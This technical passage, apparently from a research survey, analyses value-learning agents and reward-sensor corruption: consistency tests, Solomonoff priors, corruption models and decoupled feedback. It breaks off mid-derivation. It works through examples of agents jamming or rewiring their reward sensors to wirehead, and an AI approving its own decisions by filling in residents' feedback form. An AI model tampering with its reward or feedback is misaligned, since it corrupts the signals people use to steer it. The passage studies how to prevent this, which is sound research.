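Only the last candidate rewards a win on time, so it must have weight 0.6. The middle and last candidates both reward a checkmate, and their weights must add up to 0.3, so the middle one must have weight −0.3. The three weights sum to 1 and reproduce every prediction, but they are not probabilities because one is negative.

The ordinary least-squares formula returns these weights with zero error, so a designer who checked only the error would not notice the problem. The agent's first action would not reveal it either. Both endings pass the consistency test, and the algebra behind Theorem 14 also works for negative weights, so the agent values a checkmate at 0.3 and a win on time at 0.6. But if the agent then observes a reward of 1 for a checkmate, Bayes' rule gives "both count" a probability of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the agent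 values a win on time at 2, although no reward exceeds 1.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, recalls two standard objections to beliefs that break the rules of probability. Some other set of beliefs that obeys the rules is certain to be more accurate, and a person who bets on the rule-breaking beliefs can accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. In the chess example, a bet could pay 1 if the judge rewards checkmates and cost 1 if the judge rewards wins on time. It pays 0 or 1 under each of the three candidates, so it cannot lose. But the predictor's probabilities give it an expected value of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so an agent that trusted them would pay to get rid of it.

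A standard theorem about convex sets guarantees that such a bet exists whenever no valid prior does, and linear programming will find it. The bet shows where the list of candidates is too short. This one would lose only if the judge rewarded wins on time but not checkmates, which is the function missing from the list. Adding that function makes valid priors possible again, but there are many, since "both count" can have any probability from 0 to 0.3.

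A learned predictor's predictions will rarely fit a prior exactly. In the 2016 experiment, the predictions for two trusted states contain 12 free numbers (each state has seven probabilities that must sum to 1), while a prior over ten candidates has only 9, so almost any small error in the predictions would have ruled out every prior. If the designer allowed all functions from states to rewards, some prior would always fit, but one such prior is the product prior, under which every action passes.

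### The closest valid prior

The obvious fix is constrained least squares, which considers only valid priors. In the chess example, every valid prior gives a checkmate at least as high a probability of earning 1 as it gives a win on time. The closest fit gives both a probability of 0.45, with C = (0.55, 0, 0.45).

This prior is valid, but it differs from the predictor by 0.15 in both endings. Both endings now fail the test, even though both sensors are intact. An agent that could reach only these two endings would have no permitted action.

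Least squares spreads the error over all the trusted states, so none of them passes a test that demands exact equality. The prior (0.7, 0, 0.3) has a larger squared error, but it matches the prediction for checkmate exactly and puts the whole mismatch of 0.3 on the win on time, so one honest ending passes. However, the designer has to choose which honest actions to give up, and this prior gives up the win on time, which the predictor considers twice as likely as checkmate to earn a reward.

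### How much a tolerance lets through

Instead of demanding equality, the designer can let an action pass if B and C are close. The cost of doing so follows from the definitions. Let U(a) be the utility that the prior expects from action a, given by the formula in Theorem 14. Under exact agreement, the agent's value V(a) equals U(a). Without agreement, Lemma 27 still makes V(a) equal to the expected observed reward, as long as every reward the agent expects has positive probability under the prior. Subtracting one from the other gives

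V(a) − U(a) = Σ_s B(s|a) · Σ_r (B(r|s) − C(r|s)) · r.

This is the value an action gains because the agent expects better readings than its prior does. Within one state, the inner sum measures the effect of shifting probability from some rewards to others. The amount that has to shift is the total variation distance between B(r|s) and C(r|s), which is half the sum of the absolute differences. No probability can shift further than from the lowest reward to the highest, so

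V(a) − U(a) ≤ (highest reward − lowest reward) × (expected total variation distance),

where the expectation is over the states that a might lead to.

The 2016 experiment used a tolerance of 0.01 for each of its seven rewards, so the total variation distance is at most half of 7 × 0.01, or 0.035. Rewards run from −3 to 3, which gives an upper bound of 6 × 0.035 = 0.21 on what tampering can add. The actual maximum is 0.12, because the differences must sum to zero. It occurs when the agent's probability for each of the rewards 1, 2 and 3 is 0.01 higher than the prior's, and its probability for each of −1, −2 and −3 is 0.01 lower. Both figures are smaller than the best intact state's lead of about 0.27 over the next best.

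Limiting the difference in probability for each reward separately becomes useless when there are many rewards. Suppose the rewards run from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.01. The predictor spreads its probability evenly over the 300 positive rewards, and the prior does the same over the 300 negative ones. Each reward then has a probability of at most 0.0034, so every difference is below 0.01 and the action passes, even though the expected reward is about 1.5 under the predictor and −1.5 under the prior. The designer should therefore limit the total variation distance instead.

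The same distance measures how far the agent can expect its beliefs to drift. Each candidate that gives state s the reward r has an average posterior equal to its prior probability times B(r|s)/C(r|s), so the total variation distance between the average posterior and the prior equals the distance between B(r|s) and C(r|s). Even when this distance is small, individual candidates can become much more probable. If the prior gives a reward probability 0.0001 and the predictor gives it 0.01, the candidates that assign that reward become a hundred times as probable on average. Limiting the ratio instead of the difference would prevent this, but honest states would then fail because of tiny errors in the probabilities of rare rewards.

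The chess example shows how hard it can be to choose a tolerance. Suppose that the designer uses the closest valid prior, which gives both endings a probability of 0.45 whatever the condition of the sensor:

| Ending | Sensor | Predicted probability of reward 1 | Distance from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on time | Reversed | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Win on time | Intact | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Checkmate | Intact | 0.3 | 0.15 |
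| Checkmate | Reversed | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Either | Stuck at 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Either | Stuck at 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

With a tolerance below 0.05, no action passes. Between 0.05 and 0.15, the only action that passes is to win on time with a reversed sensor, so a moderately strict designer forces the agent to tamper. Once the tolerance reaches 0.15, both honest endings pass, and the agent chooses an honest win on time, which it values at 0.6. From 0.25, it prefers a checkmate with a reversed sensor, which it values at 0.7. At 0.55, it can jam the sensor, which it values at 1.

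A reasonable rule is to set the tolerance to the largest distance found in any trusted state, which is 0.15 here and happens to work. Tampering can then add at most 0.15. Intact states outside the trusted set may still fail, because their distances could be larger. The agent may also lose up to twice the bound by tampering, since a poor fit can make tampering look better than it is and the best honest action look worse by the same amount. Looking for the missing candidate is usually better than widening the tolerance.

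### Agreement on average over states

If the test held only on average over states, a relaxation that Everitt and Hutter leave open, the condition would be

Σ_s B(s|a) · B(r|s) = Σ_s B(s|a) · C(r|s) for every reward r.

If we multiply both sides by r and sum over the rewards, the left side becomes the expected observed reward, V(a), and the right side becomes U(a). The formula in Theorem 14 therefore still holds, provided that the posteriors exist. The relaxed condition also permits some honest actions that the original condition would exclude. With the closest valid prior, an action that leads with equal probability to a checkmate or a win on time satisfies the relaxed condition exactly, because the predictions of 0.3 and 0.6 average to 0.45.

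Lemma 13 does not hold under the averaged test. In the earlier example, stalemate and the bare king each have a predicted probability of 0.5 of earning 1. Under the "opposite" prior, the judge rewards exactly one of the two. The agent chooses an action that leads to either ending with equal probability and rewires its sensor to show 1 after a stalemate and 0 after a bare king. It observes a 1 half the time, as predicted under the prior, so the action passes the test. The action's value is 0.5, the same as without the rewiring. But both readings imply that the judge rewards stalemate, so the agent becomes certain of this whichever ending the judge actually rewards. If it plays again, it will act on this belief, which its own rewiring produced.

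One could instead average the condition in Lemma 13 over all the states, requiring only that the expected posterior equal the prior. This fails in the opposite way, by allowing the agent to jam its sensor at 1 in both endings. The agent then becomes certain that stalemate counts after a stalemate, and that the bare king counts after a bare king. Each belief still has an average probability of one half, so jamming the sensor satisfies the condition, but the action's value rises from 0.5 to 1.

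Requiring both averages to match is still not enough. Suppose an action always leads to stalemate and leaves the sensor stuck at 1 or stuck at 0 with equal probability. The rewards and the posteriors both have the right averages, but the agent becomes certain of whichever utility function the stuck reading supports. The original test rejects this action because it checks each state separately. So the relaxation is safe for an agent that acts once and never uses what it learns, but not for value learning, where the agent does use what it learns.

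### Two Solomonoff priors

Everitt and Hutter's other suggestion would avoid hand-written lists of candidates by using one Solomonoff prior for B, over all computable environments, and another for C, over all computable utility functions. They hope the two will be "sufficiently consistent". A Solomonoff prior weights each hypothesis by the length of the programs that produce it. Every additional bit halves a program's contribution, so simple hypotheses start out much more probable than complicated ones.

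The best-known use of this idea is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as considering every computable environment and reward function, with simpler ones exponentially more likely. AIXI maximises the reward it observes and has only one prior, so it has no second prior to match. A value learner treats reward as evidence about the utility function, so it also needs a prior over utility functions.

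Two priors can both favour simplicity and still disagree, because they measure the simplicity of different things. Suppose that the ordinary rule for scoring a lost game takes 20 bits to write as a utility function, and the variant in which the loser takes the prize takes 23. C favours the ordinary rule by 8 to 1. A program for the whole environment also has to describe the judge, the tournament and the sensor. If that description already contains the variant's rulebook, switching to the variant might add only one bit, and B would favour the ordinary rule by 2 to 1. For an honest loss, C gives the reward −1 a probability of 0.89 and B gives it 0.67. These numbers are invented, but the definitions of the priors allow this kind of gap.

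Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a related pair of priors can disagree. One covers environments that respond to the agent's actions, and the other covers the whole history of actions and observations at once. In their example, each observation repeats the agent's last action. The first prior always keeps at least a fixed amount of probability on this pattern, but for some sequences of actions the second prior's probability for it falls to zero. An agent may never produce such a sequence, because no program can compute one. Rescaling the second prior's predictions to sum to 1 also restores learning in deterministic environments. Neither prior is over utility functions, but the result shows that two priors can disagree even if both favor short programs.

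The choice of programming language is another source of disagreement. Neth explains that some Solomonoff priors predict another zero after a long run of zeros while others predict a one, depending on which operations are basic in the language. Neth also argues that computable approximations to these priors do not always converge as data accumulates. This weakens the usual reply that the priors themselves converge, because the exact priors are not computable and a real agent could use only an approximation.

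Convergence would come too late for a value learner anyway, since the test needs B and C to agree before the first action. The agent also chooses its own data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) finds that AIXI does not explore enough to correct a bad prior, so it stays biased indefinitely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a badly chosen prior makes AIXI follow a particular policy forever, even a suboptimal one, provided the policy does not do too badly. The consistency test could make this worse, because it forbids actions that lead to states where B and C disagree, and honest rewards in those states might have brought B and C into agreement.

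An exact match can also be impossible because the probabilities in a Solomonoff prior can sum to less than 1, since some programs stop producing output. If B's probabilities in a state sum to 0.9 and C's sum to 1, B and C cannot assign the same probability to every reward. A designer can rescale the probabilities, but there is more than one way to do it.

Close agreement between B and C could also be a problem. The class of all computable utility functions includes those that score the reward signal, and "the number that the sensor shows" may be much shorter to describe than anything about chess. Suppose C gives such functions a total probability of 0.9, and the position has a 0.3 chance of being worth 1. When the sensor is intact, B and C agree exactly. When it is jammed at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, so a tolerance of 0.07 would let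 the agent wirehead.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that observes a person's behaviour and looks for the simplest pair of a reward function and a planner, meaning the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. They argue that the simplest pairs include degenerate ones, such as a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does, paired with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the true reward function and the true planner also gives a pair about as simple as the correct one. The argument is partly informal because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition.

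Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions that observation cannot supply. A value learner's formula includes one such assumption, that the reward equals the state's utility. This rules out the reversed pair but not utility functions that score the reward signal, so a simplicity prior would still need to be restricted to utility functions that ignore the sensor.

### Universal agents with other utility functions

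*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function, which can be any continuous function of the agent's history of actions and observations. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, it should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. The paper shows that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, and it works out how closely a program could approximate the values of policies.

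This gives universal agents a goal other than reward but no way to learn that goal. The utility function is fixed from the start, with no prior over alternatives and no rule for updating on reward, so the paper has no C to compare with B. The function also scores histories rather than states. A designer who cares about the position on the board would have to express this through what the agent observes, and would again face the problem of the photograph taped over the lens.

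The paper's treatment of missing probability may still be useful for the agreement condition. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating missing probability as ignorance, rather than as the chance that the agent dies, which is the usual reading. A prior that sums to 0.9 then stands for every distribution that could result from adding the missing 0.1. One of their decision rules judges each policy by the worst of these distributions. The consistency test could accept C if B allows it, meaning that C(r|s) is at least B(r|s) for every reward. An agent that also assumed the worst about the missing part could never value a permitted action above U(a), because C would be one of the distributions it minimizes over. This extension follows from their definitions but is not in the paper, and it covers only missing probability, not predictions that conflict with the prior.

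Wyeth's later post *AIXI with general utility functions* says that the paper does not address how to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful. In the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, from March 2026, Wyeth adds that results about AIXI carry over to real systems at best up to constant factors, and that these factors would probably be enough to spoil value alignment. For instance, if a change of programming language doubles the odds of u₁ in the original chess example, C(u₁) goes from 2/3 to 4/5, and an honest loss that used to pass the agreement condition now fails it.

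*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, from May 2026, argues that the relationship a designer wants between a machine and a person is too complex to write down in advance. The machine would have to learn it by interacting with people, but a machine competent enough to do that could already interfere with its own training. Wyeth's posts up to August 2026 include work on mixing computable probability distributions, but none has a title about matching a utility prior to a reward predictor.

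## Deriving reward predictions from a utility prior

The designer can also write down the utility prior C first and compute the reward predictor B from it. Everitt and Hutter sketch this method in the same appendix as the extraction method, and they used it in their toy experiment to generate the predictions that the agent then had to decode. It requires solving no equations, so the designer avoids negative weights, poor fits, and having to choose between several priors that fit equally well. However, the designer must specify how every state distorts the reward.

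### From inner reward to observed reward

The new ingredient is a corruption model, B(r|s,ř), which gives the probability of observing reward r in state s when the judge sends inner reward ř. It is more general than the delusion function, because it can spread probability over several observed rewards. To get the predictor, sum over the utility functions and the inner rewards:

B(r|s) = Σ_u Σ_ř C(u) · [u(s) = ř] · B(r|s,ř).

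The predicted reward is the result of drawing a utility function from the prior, looking up the reward it gives the state, and passing that reward through the sensor. In the lost chess position, the prior gives the judge's verdict a 2/3 chance of being −1 and a 1/3 chance of being 1. Suppose the sensor sticks at 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise reports the reward correctly. The predicted probability of observing a 1 is 1/3 + 2/3 · 0.1 = 0.4.

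All the agent's beliefs now fit into one joint distribution:

P(u,s,ř,r|a) = C(u) · B(s|a) · [u(s) = ř] · B(r|s,ř).

(The paper's equation 6 prints r and ř the wrong way round in the last factor. The order here follows its text.)

Lemma 20 shows that B and C agree if the corruption model is right about intact sensors, meaning that B(r|s,ř) = [r = ř] whenever d_s is the identity. The proof substitutes this into the formula for B:

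B(r|s)
= Σ_u Σ_ř C(u) · [u(s) = ř] · [r = ř]
= Σ_u C(u) · [u(s) = r]
= C(r|s).

The second bracket removes every term except the one where ř equals r, so agreement holds in every intact state. Extraction guarantees agreement only in trusted states.

### What the designer has to specify

In the toy experiment, four rules described all the sensors because each state's number identified its sensor. Without such a label, each of the 140 combinations of state and inner reward (20 states times 7 rewards) needs its own distribution over 7 observed rewards, which makes 840 free numbers in total. If the agent's state is the internal activity of a neural network, the designer may be unable to tell which states have a faulty sensor. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the method makes unrealistic demands on the designer, and they consider extraction more feasible.

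Lemma 20 does not cover tampered states, so a designer could satisfy it by declaring every sensor intact. B would then equal C everywhere, and the consistency test would reject nothing. With the product prior, C was copied from B and the agent became a reward maximiser. Here B is copied from C, so the agent expects a jammed sensor to report losses as accurately as a working one. It therefore expects no gain from jamming the sensor, but it would believe a jammed sensor's readings.

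Overlooking a single fault is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the designer does not know that the sensor is jammed at 1 in one lost state. The state passes the test with a value of −1/3, so the agent has no reason to go there. If it ends up there anyway, it observes a 1, becomes certain that losing is good, and has a reason to lose again.

The opposite mistake, allowing for a fault in a sensor that works, rules out honest actions. If the designer assumes a 10% chance that the sensor sticks at 1, then in the lost position B assigns probability 0.4 to a reward of 1 and C assigns it 1/3, so an honest loss fails the exact test. A tolerance of 0.1 would let the honest loss pass, because the total variation distance between B and C can't exceed the assumed chance of a fault.

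### Maximising the inner reward directly

A designer who had a good corruption model would not need the test at all. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent could then maximise the expected inner reward,

Ṽ(a) = Σ_ř P(ř|a) · ř,

and they expect that this would probably solve the wireheading problem directly. Writing out P(ř|a) shows why:

Ṽ(a) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s|a) · C(u) · u(s).

This is the value from Theorem 14, but it now applies to every action, including those that fail the test. Losing is worth −1/3 whatever the agent does to its sensor.

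The corruption model has dropped out of this formula. It matters once the agent has to learn, because it allows the agent to apply Bayes' rule to the reward it actually observes:

P(u|s,r) = C(u) · B(r|s,u(s)) / B(r|s).

The original value learner treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward. The table compares the two methods after the agent observes a 1 in the lost position. The function u₂ scores a loss as 1 and has a prior probability of 1/3.

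| Sensor | Probability of u₂, taking the reading at face value | Probability of u₂, using a correct corruption model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Sticks at 1 a tenth of the time | 1 | 5/6 |
| Jammed at 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shows 1 at random, a third of the time | 1 | 1/3 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 |

The random device could pass the consistency test, because its readings had the right distribution. With a corruption model, the agent learns nothing from them, as it should. Its average posterior also equals its prior after every action:

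Σ_r B(r|s) · P(u|s,r) = C(u) · Σ_r B(r|s,u(s)) = C(u).

Lemma 13 therefore holds without restriction on actions. These calculations follow from Everitt and Hutter's definitions, but their paper gives only the formula for Ṽ. They doubt that anyone could specify B(r|s,ř) properly in most settings.

### One distribution for the world and the goal

The agent might instead learn how its data can be wrong. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe an integrated Bayesian reward predictor, which uses a single distribution ξ over both the environment and the true reward function. The environment includes the process that produces the reward data, so the agent can form and revise beliefs about faults in that process.

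To evaluate a plan, the agent imagines the futures it might lead to. Each future consists of actions and observations x and reward data d. The agent works out what it would believe about the true reward function R after that future, and scores the future accordingly:

score(x,d) = Σ_R ξ(R|x,d) · R(x).

In one of the report's scenarios, a city hands its water, traffic and public funding over to an AI system that learns residents' preferences from a web form. The system discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon approves all its own decisions. An integrated Bayesian agent would avoid this because it would know that it had written those entries and would have written them whatever the residents wanted. The entries would not be evidence about the residents, so the agent's beliefs would not change.

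A separate reward predictor that assumes its data is accurate is easy to exploit. The report gives an example in which the predictor looks up the latest reward on record for each history, and every true reward is below 1/2. A policy that records a reward of 1 for whatever it has just done scores at least twice as much as one that records rewards truthfully.

Theorem 27 in the report states what integration achieves. It compares two policies that differ only in the reward data they produce. For every environment and every true reward function, they lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. If an agent values two such policies differently, the report says it has a direct incentive to corrupt its data. The integrated agent values them equally, because the data disappear when its value for a policy π is written out:

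Σ_x Σ_d ξ(x,d|π) · Σ_R ξ(R|x,d) · R(x) = Σ_R Σ_x ξ(x,R|π) · R(x).

The right-hand side depends only on actions, observations and the true reward function, and the two policies give these the same probabilities.

Everitt and Hutter call this comparison "somewhat contrived". A policy that receives honest data usually knows more about the true reward function and should act differently as a result. The integrated agent will therefore generally prefer informative data. Honest data are often the most informative, but not always. For example, an agent that knows its sensor is reversed learns as much from it as from an intact one, so it has no reason to repair the sensor, although it also no longer misreads it.

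Designers who keep the reward predictor separate can still check the agent's plans with a corruption test.

### Good states and faulty sensors can look the same

An integrated agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but its data can still mislead it. Suppose the house robot, whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, initially assigns 60% probability to the shower being truly worth 1 and 40% to it being worth 0 and breaking the sensor. Both hypotheses predict a reading of 1, so even a thousand showers won't change these probabilities. The shower's expected value stays at 0.6, so if the best alternative is worth 0.5, the robot will stay in the shower forever.

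Everitt and colleagues model this problem as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. The corrupt version adds a function for each state that turns the true reward into the observed one, as d_s does. The agent sees only the observed reward but should maximise the true one.

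Their general impossibility result, Theorem 11, assumes that rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and that every reward function and every pattern of corruption is possible. Each world then has a mirror image in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x. A policy can't behave differently in the two worlds, so its total true rewards from both add up to t over t steps. Any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other, so no policy can push its worst-case regret below half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because these assumptions don't connect the observed reward to the true one.

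Theorem 16 gives an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of "risky" states, those not known to be safe. This result is more worrying because the agent can still fail even though the problem is much easier. Besides the safe states and the limit on corrupt ones, the theorem assumes that the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any of them. It also assumes that good states are common. For example, at most half of the risky states have a true reward below 1/2.

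The theorem covers an agent that maximises observed reward and a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward, as an integrated agent would. Both can suffer this regret in some sets of possible worlds that meet all the assumptions.

In an example with ten risky states, the agent explores and observes the rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It then settles in the state it considers best, say the one that shows 1. In another possible world, this state is really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two sensors are faulty in that world, and every observation is the same, so the agent makes the same choice and loses 0.9 at every step. Retreating to a safe state would not help, because in the proof the safe states all have the lowest reward.

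This is a worst-case result. If the agent's prior correctly treats the second world as very unlikely, the agent does as well on average as any agent could with the same information. But its success then depends on the prior over faults, and in cases like this one, no amount of reward data can correct a bad prior. The designer of a Bayesian agent that learns its own corruption model therefore still needs to know a good deal about which faults are likely.

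### Feedback about other states

Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled data as a solution. This is feedback about states other than the one the agent is in, and it could also extend a small set of trusted states. In each state, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state. These reports can come from a supervisor's evaluations or from stories, which describe how people judge events far from where the agent hears them. A person's choice of action also reveals something about the states it leads to.

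The paper gives an example with two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the states corrupts the reports it receives there.

| Feedback | Reports received in A | Reports received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

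With ordinary feedback, either report could be false, so the agent can rule out only the case where both are. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to corrupt their reports, which the agent knows is impossible.

The reports happen to agree here. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one state was faulty but not which one. Theorem 19 therefore requires, for each state, either a report from a safe state or enough reports for a reliable majority vote. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Under these conditions, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

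The proof uses random wandering, so its bound on the number of steps is very loose. For 20 states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 170 billion steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't show that it is fast. Theorem 20 adds that under the same conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent from Theorem 16 falls to zero over time. Both theorems concern the same agent, and their results differ because of the data.

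Both results, like the majority vote, require faults to depend on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for broken sensors but not for an irrational or mistaken supervisor. Without some limit on corruption, the agent can't distinguish a world with no faulty states from one in which the same reports are all false. The 2018 report leaves open how to ensure that data are rich enough for correct learning.

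### When the model of the person is wrong

Much decoupled data comes from people, so the designer needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Everitt and Hutter suggest including this model in the value-learning framework by letting r stand for a person's action and replacing the bracket [u(s) = r] with the probability that a person with utility function u takes that action in state s. If that probability is wrong, the agent will draw the wrong conclusions about u. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, have studied how wrong these conclusions can be.

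A common model assumes that people choose better actions more often, with one parameter for how consistently they do so. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong value for this parameter only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. If a person is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, their rewards look twice as large, but the best policy is the same. A value learner that uses the consistency test is more sensitive to this error, because an honest visit to a state worth 0.5 can fail the test if the state appears to be worth 1.

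Other errors can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can lead the learner to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In one of their examples, a step to the right on a slippery floor is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal. On the slippery floor, the second averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, the same as the first, so both lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, the second penalises going right.

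In this example, a smaller mistake requires a more extreme reward function. If a person slips only 1% of the time, each diagonal has to be worth 199 for the two functions to look alike. A prior that gives such functions little weight offers some protection. The rewards also depend on the direction of the move, which a utility function u(s) can't represent. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow for all reward functions that depend on the move, so they don't directly cover a short list of candidates that depend only on the state. The paper suggests that restricting the candidates may help, provided the true function is among them.

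Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if both the true and the assumed behaviour satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Small model errors also led to small reward errors in their experiments, which used simulated biases in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, and demonstrations by real people.

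Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, a reward function multiplied by 0.01 is close to the same function multiplied by −0.01. The objection is correct, so the bound proved by Hong and colleagues does not guarantee good behaviour. Hong and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence that ordinary human biases are less harmful than the worst case. This evidence is less reassuring the harder the agent optimises, because a powerful optimiser is more likely to find the unusual situations where the inferred reward is wrong.

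Recent work extends the proportional bound to learners that can't fully observe the world. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer the hidden state with an imperfect model before it can interpret people's comparisons. Its errors about the state could build up over time. They stay proportional to the error in the model if

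α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

where κ_P measures how much the predictions of the next state overlap when the current states differ, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. With κ_P = 0.7 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.75, and the accumulated error is at most four times the error added at each step. In chess, two different positions can lead to entirely different next positions, so κ_P is 0, α is at least 1, and the guarantee does not apply. Even where it does apply, the bound on the reward error has a separate term for the imperfect model, which more comparisons do not reduce.

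A model can also be wrong about what people are trying to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose goal it does not know. The paper's robot assumes that the person acts as an expert working alone. The robot and the person are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, placing it at the side or on top is equally good, so a move to the side only doubles the odds of the correct shape. If the robot starts with a 30% probability for that shape, it ends up at 46% and builds the wrong one. If it starts with a probability above 2/3 for the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it from building that shape.

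The robot's error is to ignore the possibility that the person is trying to tell it something. Its arithmetic is correct, and assuming a more rational person would not help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, in games where each goal has its own distinguishing move, a robot that expects informative moves can identify the goal after one move, whatever it believed at first. They acknowledge earlier concerns that such a robot may be more sensitive to errors in its model of the person, but argue that the robot still gives people more control.

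People may also be mistaken about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes rewarded the hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the learner knew that they believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute the reward to grasping. Modeling the judge's beliefs this way amounts to a corruption model for the judge, which the one-step model lacks because its judge always sees the true state.

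Knowing people's beliefs may still not be enough. If the evaluators always think the hand has grasped the ball, we cannot learn from their feedback how they would value a hand held in front of it. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs together cover all the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that the belief model can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. So far, they have only proposed building such models from large pretrained AI models.

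Most models of behaviour also assume that people don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human errors treats a person's policy as fixed, even though people are often still learning the task. For instance, a chess beginner may avoid a good sacrifice one month and play it the next, even though what they want hasn't changed.

The designer could try to learn the model of behaviour instead of assuming it, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it cannot be learned together with the reward function from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, however poor that behaviour is. This training needs examples in which the correct reward is known, so the designer again has to find situations where the reward can be trusted.

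## Keeping agreement while the agent learns over many steps

Everitt and Hutter proved their 2016 results for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that keeps acting revises its beliefs after every reward, so the consistency test at each later step compares the updated B and C, which may disagree even if the original B and C agreed.

Suppose the chess agent starts with C(u₁) = 2/3, loses a game with a working sensor and observes −1. C now gives u₁ probability 1. In the one-step model, B does not take earlier rewards into account, so it still gives a reward of −1 a probability of only 2/3 after a second loss. The second honest loss therefore fails the test. To prevent this, B has to learn from the first reward too. In every intact state s, it must satisfy

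B(r|s, past rewards) = Σ_u C(u|past rewards) · [u(s) = r].

A reward predictor and a utility prior that engineers build separately will rarely stay in agreement for long, because each may use evidence that the other does not. In the chess example, the predictor already included the rules of the game and the prior did not.

The opposite can happen after an accident. Suppose the agent reaches a lost position where the sensor sticks at 1 a tenth of the time, and it observes a 1. C treats the reading as accurate and gives u₂ probability 1. If B allows for the fault, it gives u₂ only 5/6. In the next lost position with a working sensor, B and C differ by 1/6, so an honest loss fails. C cannot recover by itself either, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a candidate's probability from 0.

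### The corruption test

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter propose a test that compares beliefs about the goal instead of predictions of reward. Their agent has a world model ξ, which predicts what will happen under a policy π, and a separate learner with beliefs ξ̂ about the true reward function R. As before, x stands for actions and observations and d for reward data. A policy passes the corruption test if, for every R,

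ξ̂(R|now) = Σ_x Σ_d ξ(x,d|π) · ξ̂(R|now,x,d).

The left side is the learner's current belief in R. The right side is the learner's expected belief in R, under the world model, after the agent has followed π. In the one-step model, the consistency test implied that these two were equal (Lemma 13), but here the equality is itself the test. Losing with the sensor jammed at 1 also fails this test.

Averaging over all futures makes this version too weak. It is the relaxation that let an agent jam its sensor at 1 after both stalemate and a bare king, since the changes in belief cancelled out. The formal result, Theorem 28 in the report, assumes something stricter. The equality must hold separately for every sequence x of actions and observations:

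ξ̂(R|now) = Σ_d ξ(d|x,π) · ξ̂(R|now,d).

With this condition, the data drop out of the agent's value for a policy, as the reward did in Theorem 14:

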